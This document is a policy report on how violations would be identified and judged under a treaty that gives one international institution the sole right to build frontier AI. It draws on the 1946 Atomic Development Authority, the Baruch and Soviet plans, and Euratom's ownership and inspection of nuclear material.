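# Finding treaty breaches when one international institution has the sole right to build frontier AI

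## What a treaty breach means when only one institution may build frontier AI

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would allow only one international institution to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. This arrangement is a development monopoly, and anyone else who develops frontier AI without the institution's permission engages in unauthorised development. Treaty drafts usually define frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Enforcing the treaty would mostly mean finding unauthorised development and officially deciding that it broke the rules.

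One argument for a monopoly is that a sole developer can stop to test a worrying system without a rival overtaking it. When several laboratories are racing, one that stops loses ground to the others, so each has a reason to keep its pauses short. This argument is central to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought puts most weight on the period when AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, when a chance to pause for even a few months could matter a great deal. A sole developer could also bring forward the less dangerous uses of AI and ban some of the others. It could more easily guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained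 model, which anyone who copied them could use to run the model.

Forethought holds this view tentatively and lists many drawbacks. Centralised development could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. An international bureaucracy might fall behind its competitors or make bad decisions about dangerous systems. Government involvement would probably protect weights better than private companies do, but a project with many governments has more people to monitor than a project with one.

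The benefits also last only as long as the monopoly. If a rival trains a comparable system in secret, every month the institution delays out of caution gives the rival a month's advantage. The members therefore need a way to detect the rival and an agreed way to declare that it has broken the rules.

### Joint laboratories with and without a monopoly

A joint project is a laboratory or programme that several governments own or oversee. It need not have a monopoly, though discussions of a shared international AI laboratory often treat the two ideas as one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project without a monopoly, in which "AI bridge powers" would pool computing, researchers and data. These countries are strong in all three areas but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. The paper reports that the United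 States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It projects that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, but warns that the method behind such projections is weak.

Abecassis and colleagues do not claim an exclusive right for the partnership. They assume that American and Chinese developers will carry on, and they write that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". They expect firms in the member countries to concentrate on adapting the shared models and building applications, but no firm would be required to do so. If a company in California trained a larger model than the partnership's, the partnership would face a stronger competitor, but the company would not have broken any rule.

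Members of such a partnership could still commit more ordinary breaches. A member might withhold computing time it had promised, or pass jointly developed trade secrets to a company at home. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets far more than on patents. Both breaches concern members' obligations to one another, and outsiders have no obligations to the partnership.

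Developing frontier AI outside the institution is a breach only if the institution has a legal monopoly. A laboratory could also be alone at the frontier because it is far ahead, and Forethought would accept either kind of monopoly. It suggests that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so as to stay decisively ahead. If the project relied on that lead alone, a newcomer who caught up would upset the plan without violating anything. Forethought's proposal also includes a legal monopoly, in which members agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model has no international laboratory, and leaves development to one or more companies that answer to their home government and sell shares to investors around the world.

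### Why authorisation becomes the test

Under ordinary safety regulation, many developers may train frontier systems if they meet a standard. To prove a violation, a regulator has to assess what the system can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how much damage a failure would cause. Experts disagree about all three, and an accused developer can bring in experts of its own.

A monopoly reduces the inquiry to whether a training run exceeded the training threshold, the number of FLOP above which the treaty restricts training, and whether the developer had permission. Forethought's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak, so 100,000 of them would need about 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to reach the threshold, and longer in practice. A run of this size leaves purchase records,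 electricity bills and computer logs. A judge could in principle decide the case from those records alone, without testing the model.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the verdict doesn't depend on how dangerous the work is. By this test, a careful team that trains a harmless model without permission is in breach, but a reckless team with permission is not. Supporters of a monopoly can accept that because they want to prevent the race, and even careful competitors add to it.

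The test is also less simple than it looks. If a state trains two models at 6 × 10^26 FLOP each and then combines them, it can claim two lawful runs, while its accusers will count one run of 1.2 × 10^27. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually permits more dangerous systems. Forethought's draft lets the institution move the threshold for this reason, but then the only body that may build frontier AI also decides how much computation everyone else may use for training.

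Under the same draft, a finding of breach can also depend on a judgment about safety. A member that wants to train above the threshold needs approval and must accept oversight to verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. Experts disagree on questions of this sort, so a state with a valid permit could still be accused of exceeding its terms.

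### Collecting facts, judging, reviewing, responding

Enforcement has four steps. First, inspectors, informants or intelligence services collect facts. Second, some person or body judges whether the facts amount to a violation. The official decision that a party has or has not broken an obligation is called a compliance finding. Third, another body may review that judgment. Fourth, the response might be a demand to stop, a loss of benefits, trade sanctions or something worse. Judgment and review are the subject here, because a treaty can have excellent inspectors and severe penalties but no agreed way for its members to decide whether the evidence justifies a penalty.

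In nuclear safeguards, a formal finding of non-compliance can come long after inspectors report the facts, or not at all. By November 2003 inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for years. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, found Iran non-compliant only in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. South Korean scientists had also enriched uranium without declaring it, on a much smaller scale. The board's chair recorded serious concern in November 2004, but the board made no finding of non-compliance. The difference in scale may well justify the difference in treatment, but the governments on the board made that judgment, not the inspectors.

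The second step is harder to carry out impartially under a development monopoly than under nuclear safeguards. A sole AI laboratory that also ruled on outside development would have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its potential rivals. The IAEA does not run power stations in competition with the states it inspects.

### Who could be in breach

Discussion of these treaties tends to picture one culprit, a hostile government with a hidden data centre. There are at least seven candidates.

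| Possible violator | What the breach might look like | What makes a finding hard |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member state | Trains a frontier system on its own territory | It never accepted the ban |
| Member state | Runs a secret programme after accepting the ban | It may have a vote, and friends with votes, in the body that judges it |
| Company | Trains above the threshold without permission | The treaty duty may fall on its government, which may have known nothing |
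| Host state (where the institution's facilities stand) | Seizes the data centres or shuts out other members | It controls the site, the power supply and the police |
| Contractor | Uses the institution's methods or chips for its own models | Its permitted work closely resembles the forbidden work |
| Employee | Copies the model weights | The institution may hold the only evidence and prefer silence |
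| The institution itself | Trains or releases a system against its own rules | It issues the permissions |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a non-member that trains a frontier system is not, strictly, in breach. Forethought's proposal instead makes benefits conditional on a non-member's conduct. Non-members that have verifiably not trained above the threshold without permission are "in good standing" and receive a share of profits and access to some of the project's AI models. The others lose those benefits and any AI-related trade. A decision that a country is no longer in good standing looks much like a compliance finding and may harm the country just as much, even though it has not breached the treaty.

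Treaties ordinarily bind governments, so a company that trains frontier AI in secret breaks its own country's law. Whether the treaty has also been breached depends on whether the company's government tried hard enough to stop it. Forethought would also admit companies worth more than a trillion dollars as non-voting members if they follow the institution's rules, and such a company could then be in breach itself.

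A member state, the host state, a contractor, an employee or the institution itself can commit an insider breach, which is a violation from within the monopoly. Members have judged one another before, as in Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose members ruled on rival systems. The host state is a harder problem because it can act before a committee can meet. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing in the United States and giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the American government takes over the centres. A member who used a switch would gather the facts, judge them and respond alone, perhaps within an hour, and any review would come afterwards.

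The authorisation test is least useful against the institution itself, because it authorises its own training runs. To find it in breach, someone outside the institution would have to apply a different standard, such as its safety rules or the limits of its mandate. The plans differ a good deal on this point. MAGIC is a proposal for a sole laboratory, while the later plan *A Narrow Path* puts a regulator and a tribunal beside the laboratory.

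### The political position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have proposed an international institution with the sole right to build frontier AI. A proposal may have gone unnoticed by the public, but the initiatives that governments announced that autumn were of other kinds.

The nearest proposal came on 21 September, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of frontier AI models. Its 22 signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), asked members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international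 body to oversee AI development* (2026). On that model, the institution would oversee other people's laboratories without running its own or banning theirs. The United States and China, which hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity by Abecassis and colleagues' figures, did not sign.

Those two governments had their own arrangement by the end of the month. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents it would cover, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Specialists interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought that notification of incidents was possible but did not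 expect technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. The channel would help with the first step of enforcement, establishing the facts, but each side would judge those facts for itself.

Nothing in the following weeks brought a shared laboratory closer. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that they had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that relies on its companies' lead is unlikely to hand their work to an international body. At home, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord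 on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and leaves frontier development with the companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states, open to others, will own its non-profit laboratory. These terms set up a shared laboratory but do not give it the sole right to build frontier AI.

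EFAI's scale is also modest. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years. On chips as fast as the H100, running at their rated peak, a year's allocation would come to about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold in Forethought's draft. With chips of that speed, EFAI could spend a full year's public allocation on a single model under such a treaty without needing permission. Faster chips, or the computing time that industrial partners have promised, would raise the total FLOP.

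## The Atomic Development Authority of 1946: owning the dangerous activity and punishing violators

In January 1946, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants to do the detailed work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Their plan, which the State Department published that March, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly on every stage of atomic energy that could lead to a bomb. In June the financier Bernard Baruch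 presented a harsher version to the United Nations as the official American proposal.

No government ever put either version into practice, so the case for the Authority rests on reasoning alone, with no record of running mines or catching violators. But that reasoning directly addresses what should count as proof of a breach when only one institution may do the dangerous work.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection

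After seven weeks of study, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that there was no prospect of security in a system where nations promised not to make atomic bombs, went on developing atomic energy for peaceful uses, and let international inspectors check that they kept their word. The consultants had begun with this idea, which most people held in 1945.

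The main difficulty was that peaceful and bomb programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that makes plutonium also gives off heat that can generate electricity. A plant that separates uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, can supply fuel for a power station or material for the core of a bomb. Such a plant would have been lawful in itself, so to show a violation an inspector would have had to prove that some of its output was going into weapons, or that the government meant to send it there later.

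Proving this would take many inspectors and very intrusive questions. The consultants cited an estimate that 300 inspectors would be needed at a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check people as well as gauges and keep track of where scientists and probably some students were working, and they would see industrial secrets. Their presence would constantly imply a suspicion of bad faith. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job, because its attractions were "pathetically inadequate" to the "immense and dreary task".

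The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also predicted that inspectors would fall behind the engineers they were watching. An agency that did no research could hardly look for a factory built on a principle it did not know. Inspection would leave the rivalry between nations in place, and a government that doubted its neighbour's word would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme as a precaution.

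Barnard and colleagues proposed to keep inspection but make the job small enough to be practical by changing what nations were allowed to build.

### How a forbidden plant becomes its own proof

Under the 1946 plan, the Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would do all the mining and refining, run every plant able to make bomb material in quantity, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and industry, and could run small research reactors and some power reactors under licence.

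Suppose surveyors find a reactor making plutonium. Under the Authority's monopoly, they would only have to check whether it was on the Authority's list of its own plants. The list is complete because the Authority builds every lawful plant of this kind, so an unlisted reactor breaks the treaty, whatever the operator says about its purpose. If nations were free to own such reactors, the surveyors would have to measure the reactor's output, trace the plutonium and show that some of it had gone into a weapon. The consultants reasoned the same way about uranium. A mine opened by anyone but the Authority would be a "red light", even without evidence that the ore was going to be misused.

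The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also argued that violations would be easier to detect, because an operation that should not exist is easier to notice than a lawful one that is breaking its rules. The Authority could make its own work easy to audit, for example by leaving a deposit unmined if it would be hard to monitor, or by choosing a separation method that makes theft harder. Its staff would be scientists and engineers who visited national laboratories as colleagues, and through ordinary work they would learn much of what a police inspector would have to demand. Separation plants, for instance, used enormous amounts of electricity, so staff helping a country plan its power supply would have a fair chance of noticing one.

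### Hidden plants, shifting lines and innocent miners

This argument helps an official only after he has found a plant. The consultants admitted that a determined evader could use camouflage or a remote site to make any one plant much harder to detect, but they thought the whole effort, from the mine to the bomb, was too large to hide. They therefore put their main safeguard at the start of the chain, where the Authority's geologists would survey the world's uranium and keep the right to return to any region. If that worked, the consultants did not expect to need systematic inspection of anything else.

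The Soviet bomb project offers a partial test of whether a secret programme could be detected. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime programme, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the techniques to exploit poor ore quickly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early nuclear negotiations and their lessons for AI, reports that the Soviet bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The United States had misjudged Soviet progress by years. Geologists working inside the country might well have seen what American analysts missed, but they would have needed Stalin's permission, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil.

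The consultants had only a tentative answer to such a refusal. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present a body such as the International Court with a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a closer look. If the judges were satisfied, they could ask the nation to let the Authority in. The court would rule only on access, not on whether anyone had broken the treaty. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the nation refused.

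A second weakness is that the line between forbidden and permitted activities was unclear. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or building the weapon itself. By this standard, separation plants were clearly dangerous and medical tracers clearly safe, but large power reactors, of 100,000 to a million kilowatts, fell in between. The consultants would have let nations run these reactors on "denatured" fuel, mixed with a substance that makes it useless for bombs until somebody removes the substance. The reactor's design would also have had to leave no room for inserting uranium or thorium, from which it could breed new bomb material. They estimated that a government that diverted the fuel of one such reactor would need two or three years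 to make a few weapons.

At these reactors the inspector would face the original problem again, because the plant itself was lawful and a violation would be something the operator did inside it. The exception was large, since the consultants expected such reactors to supply about half of all atomic power if the industry grew large.

A US State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), acknowledged that people had raised questions about denaturing, and Groves convened Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety it gave. In June Baruch told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated it. Zaidi and Dafoe call it technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium, but diluted uranium-235 must be separated again before it can be used in a bomb. If plutonium could not be made safe, a company running a licensed plutonium reactor would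 hold bomb material without having changed anything.

Barnard and colleagues foresaw that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and asked how the Authority could take back from nations an activity thought safe once new discoveries showed it to be dangerous. They did not settle who should redraw the line. Some changes might need the approval of individual nations, some might go to the Security Council, and the Authority might make others alone. Whoever redrew the line would also decide which existing plants had become violations.

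The consultants also read too much into a breach when they wrote that a forbidden mine would be an unambiguous sign of warlike purposes. Such a mine would clearly be a breach, but a government might open one because it feared a neighbour, and the consultants had themselves given fear as a motive for secret work under an inspection scheme. A private company might open one for profit. Uranium occurs in the same ore as vanadium, a metal used in steel, and the consultants expected the Authority to sell vanadium as a by-product of its mines. A vanadium miner who kept digging could end up with a stock of illegal uranium without intending to make bombs. The consultants' test would correctly identify him as a violator, but it would not help other governments choose between a fine and an ultimatum.

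The plan also gave no one the job of declaring a violation. The consultants wanted danger signals to come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to act on them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the plan describes enforcement as resting on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. In practice, each government would have drawn its own conclusion about a forbidden plant.

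### Baruch's list of violations

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946 to represent the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was to negotiate a plan. Baruch kept the Authority and the consultants' argument about evidence, and told the delegates that visible operation by anyone other than the Authority would be "an unambiguous danger signal". He added penalties for violators, and in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, he asked that they be as immediate and certain as possible. He wanted violations stigmatised as international crimes and suggested that individuals could be held responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, which were then under way.

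Baruch listed five kinds of violation. Some are outsider breaches, meaning work on atomic weapons or materials outside the Authority's system, and others are insider breaches. A member government that built a secret plant would be committing an outsider breach, though it would also be breaking its own promise.

| Baruch's violation | Outsider or insider | What someone would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
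| Illegal possession or use of an atomic bomb | Outsider, or an insider who took a bomb from the Authority | Who has the bomb |
| Illegal possession or separation of material suitable for a bomb | Outsider, or an insider who diverted the Authority's material | Whether the material is suitable, which depends on its amount and purity |
| Seizure of a plant or other property that the Authority owns or licenses | Insider, usually the host state | Whether the state has taken control |
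| Wilful interference with the Authority's activities | Mostly insider, such as a member that obstructs surveyors | Whether the obstruction was deliberate |
| Creating or operating a dangerous project without a licence, or contrary to one | Outsider without a licence; insider if a licence holder exceeds its terms | Whether the project is dangerous, and what the licence allowed |

The consultants' simple proof works best for bombs, bomb material and unlicensed plants. The other violations on the list require more judgment. Interference counts only if it is wilful, so the inquiry must again consider intent. A licence holder accused of exceeding its terms can argue about what they meant. Even a seizure could be disputed, since a government might send troops into a plant during a strike and say it was protecting the Authority's property. Baruch's wording also covers plants that the Authority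 only licenses, so a state that nationalised a private company's reactor could be accused of seizing it.

Baruch named no court, council or official to rule on alleged violations. The Authority would presumably bring the accusation, since it would know which licences it had issued and which of its plants it had lost contact with. Fixing the penalties in the treaty would save governments from arguing about the punishment during a crisis, but they would still have to agree that a violation had occurred.

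None of the five violations concerned the Authority's own conduct. If it ran a plant carelessly or built more bombs than its research required, the remedy would have to be political supervision. The consultants had suggested that an organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American federal agencies. Such a body could question the managers and perhaps withhold money, but these powers are much weaker than the power to find the Authority in breach of its charter.

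### Seizure and the geographic balance of plants

Baruch had good reason to list seizure by name. He thought a country starting from nothing in 1946 might need several years to make a bomb. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Although the monopoly would remove one danger, it would create another by placing working bomb-material plants on the territory of governments that had none before.

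The consultants accepted the risk that a government might seize a plant on its soil because they wanted a balance between countries. In 1946 the major atomic sites at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, so other nations had to rely on America's good intentions or build their own. The consultants therefore wanted the charter itself to include a plan for spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries. They did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country around it, and described any United Nations guard as little more than a token. Other nations would be protected by having similar plants on their own soil. If a government seized its plant from the Authority's staff, the seizure would clearly show hostile intent, and the other governments would have as good a starting point as the violator.

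To shrink the head start further, the Authority would keep stockpiles as small as was economical and store as much material as possible in a form unsuitable for bombs.

This remedy protects only the countries that have a plant. A small state next to a host would get the warning but have no means of catching up. The remedy also undermines the rule against seizure. The consultants wrote that an early signal would give the United States time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare". A government that did so would be taking the Authority's property, and Baruch's list of violations had no exception for a seizure made in response to another. If two governments seized plants within the same week, each could call the other the violator. Someone would have to establish who acted first and whether the second seizure was justified, with a year or less before either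 had a bomb.

Forethought's plan to place half of an AI project's computing outside the United States rests on similar reasoning about balance.

### The quarrel over the veto

Under the United Nations Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block the punishment of a state. Baruch told the Commission that there must be no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons. He limited this demand to atomic energy.

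Bernard Baruch opposed a veto over punishment for two reasons. The countries best able to build a bomb in secret were mostly those with a veto, so they could block punishment in the cases that mattered most. He also feared delay. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. A country that seized a plant would need perhaps a year to finish a weapon, and months of argument in the Security Council could use up most of that time.

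The speech was well received, but some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The most serious criticism came from Americans. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse and its voting rules would hardly matter. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that the other parties would then be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and describe the veto as strategically irrelevant.

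The veto would have mattered little in the worst case. A resolution would not have made Stalin give up a bomb, and a veto would not have stopped the United States from threatening him. But most entries on Baruch's list describe smaller offences, such as harassing a survey team or running a licensed reactor outside its terms. Nobody would go to war over those. Governments might cut off the offender's supply of reactor fuel, but many would want an official ruling first. A permanent member could veto the ruling to protect itself or an ally, and other governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence services or a friendly country's. The veto would therefore do more damage to judging violations than to punishing them, but Baruch and his critics argued almost entirely about punishment.

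### The Soviet plan: ban the bomb first

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different kind of treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (1946). Its signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, forbid their production and possession, and destroy existing stocks within three months, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening. Each state would also pass a law within six months to punish violators severely, according to a newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

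Gromyko argued that distrust would grow as long as any country went on making atomic weapons, and that the secret of atomic energy could not stay forever with one country or group of countries. In July he told the Commission's control committee that producing atomic weapons was incompatible with the aim of using atomic energy only for peace. *Russian Plan for Control Convention* reported his view that a ban was therefore the practical course and that other countries' plans only looked radical. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace.

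American critics read the clause on national laws to mean that each government would try its own violators and nobody would judge the government. Gromyko rejected this reading. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said on 31 July that the Soviet plan presupposed that the Security Council would act against violations and impose sanctions if necessary. His plan therefore did have a body to judge violations, which Baruch's lacked, but the Soviet Union had a veto in that body. According to the Australian account, his speech of 19 June stressed the importance of unanimity but did not deal explicitly with the veto.

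Under the Soviet draft, governments could openly run their own separation plants and reactors, and would break the treaty only by making a bomb. An accuser would have to find the bomb or evidence of what the plants were for. The draft was close to the scheme that the American consultants had studied and rejected, but it provided for less inspection.

Still, the Soviet objections to the American plan had some merit. Acheson's committee had told Byrnes that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. Other countries would open their uranium deposits to survey early in the process, and the United States would hand over its weapons near the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the process with little loss. The consultants had also suggested that the Authority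 might have to certify its control of raw materials before it moved on to other tasks. A dispute over that certification could have delayed American disarmament for years without the United States breaching any obligation.

Surveys also carried a physical risk, because they would have revealed the location of Soviet mines and plants to a country that had atomic bombs. Several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, argued in these years for using force to prevent the Soviet Union from obtaining the bomb. Soviet officials also doubted that the Authority would be neutral. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American".

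Stalin might have rejected even a fairer plan. He and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and kept negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union was also interested in the propaganda value of the talks.

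### The vote of 30 December and the later reports

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, and on 30 December the Commission adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report recommended an international agency of control and inspection and held that no nation should have a veto over punishment for a violation, according to a New York Herald Tribune story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote took place in the Commission, not in the Security Council as Zaidi and Dafoe state. The report then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and Gromyko had already argued that the plan violated the Charter.

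The ten governments in the majority had now agreed that a violator should not be able to veto its own punishment. They could not impose that rule by themselves, because a treaty without a veto still needed the consent of the state that most wanted to keep the veto.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the American Congress, recounts that the Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. In June the Soviet Union moved some way towards inspection by proposing an international control commission that would visit atomic plants periodically, open a special investigation when it suspected a violation, and recommend measures to the Security Council. This would have separated fact-finding from judgment more clearly than Baruch's plan did. But nations would still have owned the plants, and the Security Council would still have made the final decision, which any permanent member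 could veto.

The UN Security Council made no decision on the Commission's second report, in September 1947. In its third, in May 1948, the Commission reported a stalemate in the negotiations. Most of the Commission then supported an American proposal to suspend its work. The Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, objected in the Security Council that this would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons. The Assembly kept the talks going for a while, but they stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned of the Soviet test.

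### How far the argument carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear negotiations are a single case and that AI differs from atomic energy in several ways. Some of these differences affect the consultants' idea of proof. In 1946 uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and it had few commercial uses, so a treaty could reasonably make possessing it a violation in itself. AI was already in use across the economy when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote, and the chips that train a frontier system also do ordinary commercial work. A treaty could hardly outlaw possessing them, which is one reason AI proposals set training thresholds instead. Under such a threshold, a large data centre is lawful in itself, so inspectors have to find out what its owner is running there, which is the kind of inquiry the consultants had hoped to spare them.

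Private companies do most frontier AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. An unexplained separation plant in 1950 would almost certainly have belonged to a state, but an unexplained training run might belong to a firm whose government knew nothing about it. Zaidi and Dafoe also judge AI harder to verify from outside than nuclear technology, and note that it has lower barriers to entry. Both points weaken the consultants' assurance that the total effort would be too big to hide, though the largest training runs of 2026 need a great deal of electricity and equipment.

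Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like an existential threat. The same conflict between openness and security applies to AI, because inspectors who examine a data centre closely enough to rule out a forbidden training run might learn things that its owner considers vital to national security. A government that refuses them entry may have a secret programme, or it may have only ordinary military secrets. Asking a court to rule on access, as the consultants suggested, would help if the treaty made defying the court a violation.

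According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Lilienthal later acknowledged that the approach had been misguided and that atomic energy had not developed as he and other experts expected in the 1940s. The consultants drew their line between safe and dangerous work within a year of the first bomb, before anyone had built a commercial power reactor. An institution with a monopoly on frontier AI would have to draw its own line with similarly limited knowledge, and keep the power to move it.

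Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that for AI, too, a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The 1946 talks are weak evidence for this, because Gromyko's proposed ban, which involved no monopoly, also failed. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is better evidence, because it left nuclear plants in national hands and won wide acceptance. Its inspectors therefore face the difficulty the consultants described. A declared enrichment plant is usually lawful, so they have to show that something improper is going on inside it.

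## Euratom: a community that owns nuclear material and inspects its members

In 1957, the year the IAEA came into being, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which kept part of the 1946 idea. Governments and companies would build and run their own reactors, but the Community would own the plutonium and enriched uranium in them, and an agency would have the sole right to sign contracts for nuclear fuel. The treaty took effect in January 1958 and is still in force, so Euratom, unlike the Atomic Development Authority, has a record of findings against a company, a member government and the Community's own executive.

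### Who owns, buys and checks the material

Under Article 86 of the treaty, the Community owns all "special fissile materials" (plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) that are subject to its inspection, whoever made or imported them. Article 87 gives the lawful holder an unlimited right to use and consume the material, provided it obeys the treaty's rules. A power company that buys enriched fuel burns it and bears any loss, much as an owner would. The Community's title matters mainly when the company breaks the treaty's rules, because its right to the fuel depends on obeying them.

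The monopoly on supply was meant to be fair as well as safe. Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) bases supply on equal access to sources, so that no country or company can control the uranium supply. The Supply Agency has first refusal on whatever producers in the Community offer, and it alone may conclude contracts to supply ores and fissile materials from inside or outside the Community. Karl Roemer, who advised the European Court of Justice as Advocate General, called this a "compulsory centralization" of supply and demand in a 1971 opinion reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. A supply contract without the Agency's signature breaks the rules whatever the buyer wants the uranium for. The 1946 plan applied the same simple test to plants instead of trade.

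Under Article 77, the European Commission, the Community's executive body, must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder declared. Operators describe their installations to the Commission and keep a running account of every batch, and inspectors compare the accounts with the stock. Article 81 gives the inspectors access at all times to the relevant places, data and staff. If an operator shuts them out, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and he must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek his approval afterwards. In either case, the national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. The American consultants of 1946 also considered asking a court for access, but had no answer for a country that ignored the court.

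Article 84 exempts material from inspection while a state is specially processing it for defence and after the state has placed it in a military establishment. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty took effect, without breaching it. The Court of Justice later ruled that military installations fall outside the treaty altogether, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The Commission had complained that Britain did not tell it of plans to decommission a military reactor in London. Euratom can therefore detect a false declaration about civilian fuel but cannot object to a member's openly military programme. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not cover military laboratories, the ones that worry other governments most.

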